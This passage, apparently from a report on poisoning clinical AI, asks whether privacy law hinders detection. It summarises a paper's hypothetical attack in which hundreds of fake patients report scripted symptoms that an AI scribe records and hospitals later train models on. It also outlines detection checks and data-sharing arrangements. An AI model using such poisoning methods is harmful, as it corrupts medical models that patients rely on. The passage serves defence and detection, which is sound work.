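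### Does privacy law hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps attackers avoid detection. In one hypothetical attack they describe, 200 to 500 people book appointments over 12 to 18 months and report scripted symptoms. An AI scribe writes these down, and the hospital later trains its models on the records. Each visit looks genuine, so finding the pattern requires comparing many patients' records. The researchers say that the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict that kind of comparison, and that most hospitals avoid it for fear of breaking the rules.

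The same paper undercuts the stronger form of this claim by acknowledging that HIPAA allows the use of patient data for running health care and that the GDPR allows it for legitimate security interests. The researchers conclude that hospitals face "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They do not measure how much privacy law delays detection, and they have low confidence in the fake patient scenario, which has no precedent.

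Much of the investigation needs little or no patient data. Comparing hashes, settings and change records needs none. Replaying X-rays and counting errors by ward do require patient data, but a hospital can use its own patients' data on its own computers. The researchers say the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated analysis with legal or similarly significant effects on people. An analysis that leads an engineer to repair a labelling script has no such effect, although one that labelled certain patients as suspected impostors might. Privacy law can also require some of these checks. According to the FDA's guidance, HIPAA may require organisations to protect the integrity of health information as well as its confidentiality.

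The objection is stronger when several unrelated hospitals need to compare results. If the two hospitals in the invented case had belonged to different owners, they could have exchanged the counts in the table without sharing patient records. But small counts can identify people, and the second hospital had only 15 pneumonia cases in intensive care. Sharing the X-rays would need a legal agreement. Hospitals that use the same product should therefore agree in advance which figures they will share after an alarm, who may see them and the smallest group they may report.
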